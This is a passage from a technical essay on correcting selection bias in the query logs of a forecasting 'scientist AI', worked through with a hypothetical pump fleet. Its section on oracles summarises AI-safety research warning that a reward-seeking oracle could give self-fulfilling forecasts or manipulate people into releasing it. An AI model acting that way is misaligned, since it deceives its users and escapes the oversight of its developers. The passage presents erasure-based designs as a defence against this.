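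| | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pumps | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Noisy pumps asked about | 400 | 475 |
| Quiet pumps asked about | 225 | 675 |
| Failures among pumps asked about | 164.5 | 203.5 |
| Failure rate in the log | 26.3% | 17.7% |

The reminder led to 525 extra questions and added 39 failures to the log. The pumps that operators asked about only because of the reminder therefore have a failure rate of $39/525 = 7.4\%$. An analyst can calculate this without knowing which pumps they are. But 7.4% is neither the rate for the fleet nor the rate for the pumps that people usually ask about. Manski criticises economists for choosing to study such groups because their averages are easy to calculate.

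Analysts who do not want to extrapolate can use the instrument to narrow a worst-case range. Since the two halves have the same true failure rate, that rate must lie in both of their ranges. Manski gives an example with three clinicians whose patients have the same chance of survival. The separate ranges are 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1, which overlap only from 0.5 to 0.6. For the pumps, the gain is modest. The range is 3.3% to 90.8% for the half without the reminder and 4.1% to 81.1% for the other half, so the combined range is 4.1% to 81.1%.

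James Heckman's selection model, from the 1970s, produces a single number by assuming a particular relationship between the inclination to ask and the outcome. For an outcome with two values, a common version is

$$S = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 R + v > 0, \qquad Y = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \beta + \varepsilon > 0,$$

where $R$ is 1 if the reminder arrived. The hidden terms $v$ and $\varepsilon$ follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. If $\rho$ is positive, the pumps that people are most inclined to ask about are also the most likely to fail. The two halves of the fleet show how quickly the failure rate falls as people ask about more pumps, and the normal curve extends this trend to the pumps nobody asked about.

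Fitting this model to the table gives a fleet failure rate of 4.7%, which is much closer than 26.3% to the true rate of 5.8%, but still too low. The model estimates that pumps nobody asked about even after the reminder fail only 0.8% of the time, when the real figure is 2.2%. A bell curve describes rattling poorly because a pump either rattles or doesn't. Without an instrument, the estimate would depend entirely on the assumed curve.

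The method also fails if the instrument affects the outcome in some other way. A reminder might prompt operators to grease their bearings, and a storm that cuts off the AI might also damage the pumps. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) used interruptions of ChatGPT to estimate how using AI affected students' grades. Developers could instead use outages to study selection, by comparing the outcomes of cases that arose during an outage with those of cases that arose at other times. A short outage may be of little use, since an operator with a rattling pump can ask the next day.

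Harris, Eckhardt and Goldfarb (2024), in *Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses*, show that ordinary survey reminders can serve as instruments even if nobody randomised them, provided that the answer people would give does not change over time. If it does change systematically, randomising the number of reminders is not enough. For example, a pump's bearing wears a little more each week, so it is more worn when an operator asks about the pump after the third reminder than it was at the first.

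Some instruments change too few people's decisions. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) randomly varied rewards and reminders to correct a survey of researchers for nonresponse. The response rate was 1.9% with neither and about 4.5% with the highest levels of both. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) used the same approach for a survey that 3.3% of 131,672 recipients completed. In both surveys, any estimate for all researchers has to extrapolate to the more than 95% who did not answer.

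### A test against official records

A Norwegian survey about how the 2020 lockdown affected work provides a rare test of these corrections. Statistics Norway invited a random sample of adults, about half of whom took part, and could look up the earnings and employment of everyone invited in official records. Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021), in *Selection in Surveys*, found large differences between people who answered and people who did not. Adjusting for many recorded characteristics did little to reduce these differences, and some common ways of reweighting made the bias worse. Worst-case bounds, milder assumptions and selection models gave either very wide ranges or answers far from the truth.

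Harris and colleagues later rebuilt a version of the data from the published averages and applied Heckman's model, with the reminder as the only instrument.

| | Official records | People who answered | Heckman's model | Dutz and colleagues' model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Monthly earnings before lockdown | $3,095 | $3,668 | $3,197 | $3,368 |
| Employed after lockdown | 49.4% | 63% | 52.1% | 53.6% |
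| Lost over 20% of earnings | 14.8% | 13% | 11.6% | 14.2% |
| Lost their job | 9.1% | 3% | 2.6% | 9.1% |

Heckman's model removed most of the error for earnings but didn't help with job losses. The share of people who had lost their job was 3% both among those who answered at once and among those who answered after the reminder, so the model had no trend to extend. Harris and colleagues suggest that people who have suffered a setback may be especially reluctant to answer questions about it, and they advise caution with outcomes that are rare or unpleasant. Many outcomes a scientist AI's users care about, such as readmissions and breakdowns, are both rare and unpleasant.

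The last column comes from a model that separates non-respondents who saw the invitation and declined from those who never saw it. Dutz and colleagues introduced this distinction because payments and reminders changed the mix of respondents in opposite directions. Higher payments raised the response rate but attracted people who were even less like the non-respondents. Pumps could similarly be missing from a query log because some operators decide that a question is not worth the trouble and others forget that the AI exists. A price cut would mainly affect the first group and a reminder the second, so neither would necessarily reveal much about the rest of the fleet.

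### Negative controls and proxies

The waterworks could also look for negative controls, outcomes that an overhaul could not have changed, as *The Illusion of Intervention* did for simulated people. Pumps with worn bearings draw more current, so last year's electricity readings would be suitable. Suppose 30% of noisy pumps and 5% of quiet ones had a high reading, and no operator looks at the meters. In the log, 28% of the overhauled pumps had a high reading, compared with 13% of those left alone. An overhaul this year cannot have raised last year's electricity use, so the two groups must have differed beforehand.

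The same readings can reveal selection if the waterworks has them for every pump. Readings are high for 21% of the pumps in the log and 7.5% of the fleet. This comparison takes little work and no new experiment, so it is an obvious first check for a developer with complete background data. A difference is strong evidence of a problem. Finding no difference is only weak evidence against one, because the readings might not differ if, for example, operators were reacting to a smell of burnt insulation unrelated to the bearings.

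Proximal methods go further and use such proxies to remove the bias. They need two proxies that are related to the hidden reason in separate ways. Suppose the log also records whether a laboratory found metal in the pump's oil, which it does for 60% of noisy pumps and 10% of quiet ones. Developers give every pump one score if its electricity reading was high and another if it was normal. They choose the two scores so that, among the 605 pumps left alone, the scores add up to the number of failures both for pumps with metal in the oil and for pumps without it:

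$$38.025\,h_{\text{high}} + 122.475\,h_{\text{normal}} = 48.81,$$
$$42.225\,h_{\text{high}} + 402.275\,h_{\text{normal}} = 39.29.$$

The coefficients are the expected numbers of pumps with high and normal readings, first among the pumps with metal and then among those without. The solution is a score of 1.464 for a high reading and −0.056 for a normal one. The average score is correct within each kind of pump, although the scores are not probabilities. The whole fleet has 750 high readings and 9,250 normal ones, so the scores add up to $750 \times 1.464 - 9{,}250 \times 0.056 = 580$ failures. This matches the true rate of 5.8%, and the calculation doesn't require recording or measuring the noise.

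The method depends on several conditions that developers cannot fully test from the log. The meter readings must not influence who asks or what they do, and the oil test must provide no information about failure or electricity use beyond what the bearing explains. An operator who asked because of a high reading would break the first condition. Two-valued proxies can separate only two kinds of pump, so developers need richer proxies if operators react to rattles, smells and leaks. Even when every condition holds, the scores are sensitive to chance. Five extra failures among the pumps without metal in their oil, which would not be unusual, would raise the estimate from 5.8% to 7.1%.

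### Learning causes from selected cases

A Scientist AI is supposed to form its own theories about what causes what, so selection could affect the structure of its causal model as well as its failure rates. *When Selection Meets Intervention* (Luo, Dong et al., 2025) shows that this can happen even when researchers intervene on the cases in their data.

In one of their examples, blood glucose and hearing are unrelated in the population, but both contribute to Alzheimer's disease. A study enrols only Alzheimer's patients, so the two appear related among its subjects. Doctors then lower the blood glucose of a random half of the patients. Hearing is the same in both halves, since glucose has no effect on it, but the relationship between glucose and hearing changes. Comparing the two halves with a standard algorithm would lead to the false conclusion that hearing affects blood glucose.

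The study selected patients by their glucose levels before treatment, but the usual way to represent selection in a causal diagram treats them as if they had been selected afterwards, so it does not prevent this mistake. Luo and colleagues therefore draw two linked copies of the affected variables, one for the world before the intervention, where selection takes place, and one for the world the researchers observe afterwards.

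In a second example, an ecologist studies only fields with many pests. Shrubs reduce pests only by attracting birds, which eat the pests. After she plants more shrubs, fields with more shrubs have fewer pests even when the number of birds is the same. This pattern comes from how she chose the fields, but it makes her wonder whether the shrubs also repel pests directly.

A query log has the same order of events, because operators ask about a pump before they overhaul it. A pump with a new bearing runs quietly, but it is in the log because it used to rattle. A system that inferred the reason for the question from the pump's current condition would conclude that people ask about quiet pumps. Luo and colleagues give an algorithm that accounts for the order and can recover some of the causal relations and some of the selection, but different explanations may still fit the data equally well. The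 algorithm also needs observations with and without the intervention. It assumes that researchers choose whom to treat without regard to the subjects' condition, which is false when operators overhaul the pumps that sound worst.

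## Randomising questions, answers and actions

The waterworks could make that assumption true by deciding some overhauls by lottery. It could also use a lottery to decide which answers its operators read, or which pumps the AI is asked about. These lotteries remove different biases, so the choice depends on which bias the developers are worried about.

### Hiding some of the answers

The idea of hiding answers at random comes from research on AI safety. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions, which tries to get as much reward as possible. If it earned a reward whenever a forecast came true, it could choose answers that make themselves come true, or that manipulate people into releasing it. Their counterfactual oracle avoids this as follows:

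1. Somebody asks about a quantity $F$ that a machine can check later, such as a share price in three months.
2. The oracle produces an answer $o$, and a random draw decides whether to hide it. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure event, $E$, and give it a small probability.
3. If the draw does not hide the answer, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
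4. If the draw hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits until it can measure $F$ and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward is therefore

$$R = I_E \, S(F, o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise. $S$ is a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle does best by reporting its true expectation. One example is $-(F - o)^2$. Since only hidden answers count, the best answer is $E(F \mid E)$, the expected value of $F$ if nobody reads the forecast.

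Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company earned a fixed profit if its forecast stayed hidden. If people read the forecast, the company earned 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero only on hidden forecasts. For a company that would have earned 6, the network learned to forecast 6, and publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. The consistency condition that Bengio and colleagues set for released forecasts would give 10.5, the only forecast that comes true when people read it.

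The design has practical limits. After an erasure, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment when the answer stays hidden.

Some later work models the erasure instead of carrying it out. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), the oracle's reward depends on an imagined world in which nobody reads the answer, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing the real one. In a variant from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasures happen only in the world the system uses for planning. Imagined erasures may remove the incentive to manipulate, but they don't produce new outcomes to learn from.

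A scientist AI trained in a consequence-invariant way gets no reward for the effects of its answers, so it would not need erasures as an incentive. Its developers could still use real erasures to collect outcomes that no answer had influenced, and add those outcomes to the next dataset as ordinary records.

### Holdout sets in medicine

Medical statisticians arrived at a similar method for a different reason. Hospitals use risk scores to decide whom to treat, and successful treatment makes high-scoring patients look safer than they were. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a drug that raises the risk of an emergency admission. Doctors see from the score that the drug is dangerous and take patients off it, so fewer of them end up in hospital. A new score fitted to these data will underestimate the danger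 of the drug. If analysts keep replacing the score this way, it may settle at a value that predicts its own effect, or swing between two values.

Liley and colleagues discuss several remedies, including a holdout set, a group of patients for whom the hospital does not calculate the score. Analysts fit the next score to these patients only. If the hospital picks them at random, comparing them with everyone else resembles a clinical trial of the score. But patients in the holdout set lose whatever benefit the score would have brought them.

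Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, work out how large the group should be. Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For women in the holdout set, nobody would calculate the score at the first scan, and doctors would decide about aspirin as they did before it existed. If $N$ is the total number of patients and $n$ the number held out, the expected cost is

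$$\ell(n) = k_1 n + k_2(n)\,(N - n),$$

where $k_1$ is the cost per patient without a score and $k_2(n)$ the cost per patient with a score fitted to $n$ people. A larger holdout set improves the next score but deprives more people of the current one. For about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best size came out at 10,271, or 2.6% of the total, with a 90% interval from 8,103 to 12,438. This is a rough guide because Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues had to use synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves with $n$.

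They also argue that refusing to withhold the score from anyone can be the less ethical choice, since an outdated or biased score harms every later patient. They concede that this argument fails where it is unacceptable for even one person to go without a score. They warn that it isn't enough to use patients who had a score but no treatment. Those patients are not a random group, because doctors presumably had reasons for leaving them untreated.

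Holdout patients still get the care their doctors choose, so their outcomes reflect the doctors' judgement. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that some women in the data behind the original score may have taken aspirin because their doctors were already worried, which would make those women's risk look lower. The same problem arose with asthma and pneumonia, and hiding the score does not solve it.

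A holdout set also covers only patients who are already in the system. This gap may be minor for pre-eclampsia, because the score is meant for every woman who comes for a first scan. It is serious for a query log such as the pump log, which is biased even though every answer stayed in its envelope.

Suppose the operators now open the envelopes and, because of the forecasts, overhaul every noisy pump they ask about. The failure rate in the log falls from 16.7% to 13.5%. If the system withholds a fifth of the answers at random, the pumps in that fifth will still fail at a rate of about 16.7%. Comparing the two rates shows that the answers prevent about three failures per hundred questions. But a model retrained on the withheld fifth would learn the 16.7% rate from pumps the operators asked about and apply it to thousands of quiet pumps.

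Bengio and colleagues' Predictor has to learn the consequences of releasing a forecast, so they propose creating toy situations in which a forecast can affect its own outcome, and adding the results to the dataset. They don't describe an experimental design. Developers could learn more by randomising the released forecasts, but some users would then get figures the developers knew to be wrong. Such tests probably belong in games and simulations rather than in real settings such as hospitals.

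### Audit questions

To correct for people's choice of questions, developers have to ask some questions that nobody had a reason to ask. They draw entries at random from a list of situations, such as the waterworks' register of pumps, ask the Predictor a question about each, and seal the answers. At the end of the year, they record every outcome, whether or not anyone wanted to know it. They also mark each record as an audit and store the probability of drawing that entry.

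Suppose the waterworks draws 500 pumps. About 23 will fail, and the 95% margin of error around the 4.6% rate is

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.046 \times 0.954}{500}} = 1.8 \text{ percentage points}.$$

If the log's 16.7% rate applied to the whole fleet, about 83 pumps would fail, so the two rates would be easy to tell apart. Even 100 pumps would usually be enough, since about 5 would fail rather than the 17 expected at the log's rate. Similarly, the smallest of the three vaccine surveys was the most accurate.

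Unlike the reference sample used for reweighting, an audit does not require anyone to listen to the pumps or to know why operators ask, but it does require waiting a year for the outcomes.

An audit can also outweigh the Predictor's preference for simple explanations, which earlier favoured "people ask at random" by 1,024 to 1. An audit with 23 failures in 500 favours a fleet with 4.6% failures over one with 16.7% by more than $10^{15}$ to 1. The Predictor would then have to attribute the log's high failure rate to the way people ask, provided it can represent the difference between a lottery and an operator's choice.

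Rare events need far larger audits. If something happens in one case out of 10,000, an audit of 500 cases has a 95% chance of missing it. The 1.8-point margin for the pumps is 40% of the rate, and estimating a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same relative precision would take about 240,000 cases. Many of the harms a guardrail is supposed to prevent are probably at least this rare.

Stratified sampling can reduce the number of cases needed. Developers divide the list into groups, draw more heavily from the groups where the outcome is more common or more uncertain, and weight the results to account for each case's known chance of being drawn. Suppose 90% of the rare events happen in a known 1% of situations. If developers take 23% of the audit from that group, they need about 40,000 cases instead of 240,000. The gain is smaller for the pumps. If an inspector first listened to the whole fleet,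 500 well-chosen pumps would give about as much precision as 750 drawn without regard to noise. Developers could also use the Predictor's estimates to form the groups. Bad estimates would make the audit less precise but not biased, because the developers would still know every pump's chance of being drawn.

Often no list exists of all the occasions when a driver might have wondered about steering left, a manager about a project, or a patient about a symptom. Developers could ask a random group of people to write down every decision they make in a day, but people might overlook decisions that never struck them as worth asking about. For such topics, an audit may have to cover a narrower range of situations than users ask about.

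The draw is also not much use if too many outcomes go missing, as about half the answers did in the Norwegian lockdown survey. Suppose the waterworks never learns what happened to 10% of its 500 audit pumps. If we ignore sampling error and assume nothing about the missing pumps, the failure rate could be anywhere from 4.1% to 14.1%, which still excludes 16.7%. With 20% missing, the range would be 3.7% to 23.7%, which includes 16.7%, so the audit could no longer show that the log was wrong.

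Following up the outcomes is the main expense, since asking the Predictor 500 extra questions should cost little. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. The waterworks would also have to repeat the audit as its pumps and maintenance change, and two audits of 500 cases could reveal only a change of more than about 2.6 percentage points in the failure rate. The people in a hospital audit have not asked the system anything, so the hospital may need their consent to use their records.

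Operators still choose the maintenance for audit pumps, so in an audit, as in the complete pump records, an overhaul would appear to multiply the risk by five.

### Randomised actions

To find out how an overhaul affects a pump's chance of failing, the waterworks has to choose at random which pumps to overhaul. Suppose it draws pumps from the whole fleet and tosses a coin for each. On average, the two groups have the same share of noisy pumps and are alike in every other unrecorded feature, so 5.8% fail without an overhaul and 2.9% with one. No other method described so far gives this answer without assuming something about why operators overhaul some pumps and not others.

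The waterworks would need about 770 pumps in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level. If it ran the trial only on pumps that operators had asked about, 140 in each group would be enough, because those pumps fail far more often (26.3% without an overhaul and 13.2% with one). This smaller trial is better for advising operators who ask, but it would not show what an overhaul would do for the rest of the fleet.

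In a randomised trial, overhauling one pump must still not affect another, for instance by shifting the load between them. If operators ignore the coin and overhaul a rattling pump anyway, comparing the overhauled pumps with the others brings the confounding back. The waterworks would then have to compare the pumps by the group the coin assigned them to, or use the coin toss as an instrumental variable.

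Randomising is often unethical or impossible. A doctor should not send a patient home at random if she believes he is in danger there, and no one can randomise whether a driver steers away from a child. Doctors can justify a trial when they are undecided between two treatments, but the results then apply mainly to the kinds of patients they are undecided about. A government that can pass a climate law only once has no comparison group.

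Sometimes researchers can choose an alternative to the AI's answer at random. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine asking an oracle which research project on a list is most likely to succeed. They suggest funding both the project it names and another drawn at random from the list, and comparing the two. One random project is a weak basis for comparison, but over many rounds the random choices would show how projects on the list do when they aren't picked for their promise.

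### Combining a small random sample with a large log

Random samples are expensive and logs are cheap, so statisticians have looked for ways to use both. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from a model $f$ that can predict the outcome for every case. They average its predictions over a large set of $N$ cases without known outcomes, then use a small set of $n$ cases with known outcomes to subtract the model's average error:

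$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i) - Y_i\big).$$

For the waterworks, the large set is the register and the small one is the audit. If a Predictor trained on the log gives every pump 16.7%, the audit shows that this is 12.1 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 4.6%. The corrected estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the Predictor is. It has the same form as the doubly robust estimator, except that the developers know each pump's chance of being drawn because they ran the lottery.

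In this example the predictions are the same for every pump, so they don't make the estimate any more precise than the audit alone. Suppose instead that each pump has a microphone, and the Predictor has learned from the log to give noisy pumps a 25% chance of failing and quiet ones 1.9%. Its average over the fleet is 4.2%, and the audit raises this to 4.6%. The margin of error falls from 1.8 points to 1.7, as if the audit had included about 575 pumps instead of 500. The gain is small because the sound isn't enough to tell which noisy pumps will fail.

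The better a model's predictions, the fewer known outcomes researchers need. Angelopoulos and colleagues compared the number needed to reach a statistical conclusion with and without a model's predictions. The predictions reduced it from 799 to 316 in a study of protein structure, and from 449 to 189 for the share of galaxies with spiral arms, but only from 900 to 764 for gene expression. In all their applications, treating the predictions as if they were real outcomes gave an interval that missed the true value.

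The basic method assumes that both sets of cases come from the same population, although Angelopoulos and colleagues extend it to some kinds of population shift. A query log therefore cannot replace the audit. If the Predictor correctly gives every pump 4.6% and a developer checks it against the 1,250 logged outcomes, its estimate will look 12.1 points too low, and correcting it will wrongly raise the estimate for the fleet to 16.7%. The method also assumes that the model was not trained on the outcomes used to correct it, so developers have to keep some audit records out of training.

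Later versions multiply the predictions by an adjustable weight $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the plain audit result, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the formula above. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that any fixed weight keeps the estimate unbiased, and that a suitable one guarantees the estimate is no more variable than the audit alone. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) cites other extensions for stratified samples and samples with unequal chances of selection, which developers would need for rare events.

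Experimental grounding does something similar for the effects of actions. Kallus, Puli and Shalit (2018), in *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding*, combine a large set of ordinary records with a small randomised trial that may cover only some kinds of cases. Let $\tau(x)$ be the true effect of an action on cases with recorded features $x$, and $\omega(x)$ the difference between treated and untreated cases in the records. The gap between them,

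$$\eta(x) = \tau(x) - \omega(x),$$

is the error due to unrecorded reasons. The method first estimates $\omega(x)$ from the large set. It then uses the trial to estimate $\eta(x)$ as a simple function, such as a straight line, and adds the two together.

Suppose the effect of an overhaul depends on a pump's age, and a trial covers only pumps under ten years old. In the log, overhauled pumps fail more often than the others, by 4 points at age 2, 1 point at age 8 and 2 points at age 16. In the trial, an overhaul lowers the risk of failure by 4 points at age 2 and 10 points at age 8. The correction to the log is therefore −8 points at age 2 and −11 at age 8. If the correction continues in a straight line, it is −15 at age 16, and an overhaul lowers the risk of a 16-year-old pump by 13 points. Extending the trial's results in a straight line would have given 18 points, because the trial contains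 no sign that the trend changes in older pumps.

The weak point is the assumption that the correction grows in a straight line with age. If it stopped growing after age 8, the true reduction at age 16 would be 9 points, and the mistake would not show up in either the log or the trial. Kallus and colleagues argue that their assumption is still weaker than the usual one that all confounders are on record, which amounts to assuming that $\eta(x)$ is zero everywhere. Their method also allows unrecorded factors to affect which cases enter the large set, as happens in a query log. But once the recorded features are known, whether a case is in the trial must be unrelated to its outcome. A trial that used only pumps people had asked about would violate this condition if the target were the whole fleet.

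If all pumps have identical records, there is only one effect to estimate, and the correction replaces the log's figure with the trial's, so the log adds nothing. The log becomes useful when effects vary across many recorded features and the bias follows a simpler pattern.

Kallus and colleagues tested the method on the test results of 4,218 first-grade pupils whom a Tennessee experiment had randomly assigned to small or regular classes. They created a biased dataset by removing the better-scoring half of the pupils in small classes, and kept a small unbiased sample from rural and inner-city schools only. Their method predicted the effect of class size on other pupils more accurately than standard methods that used either dataset alone. Because the researchers introduced the bias themselves, the test doesn't show how often the bias in a real log would be simple enough to correct.

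For the pumps, the possible lotteries compare as follows:

| What the lottery decides | Bias it removes | Bias that remains | Failure rate it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone reads the answer | Effect of the answer | Choice of questions and of actions | 16.7% |
| Which pumps the questions are about, with answers sealed | Choice of questions | Choice of actions | 4.6% |
| Which of the pumps people asked about get an overhaul | Choice of actions | Choice of questions | 26.3% without an overhaul, 13.2% with one |
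| Which pumps enter a trial, and which of those get an overhaul | Choice of questions and of actions | Gaps in the register or in follow-up | 5.8% without an overhaul, 2.9% with one |
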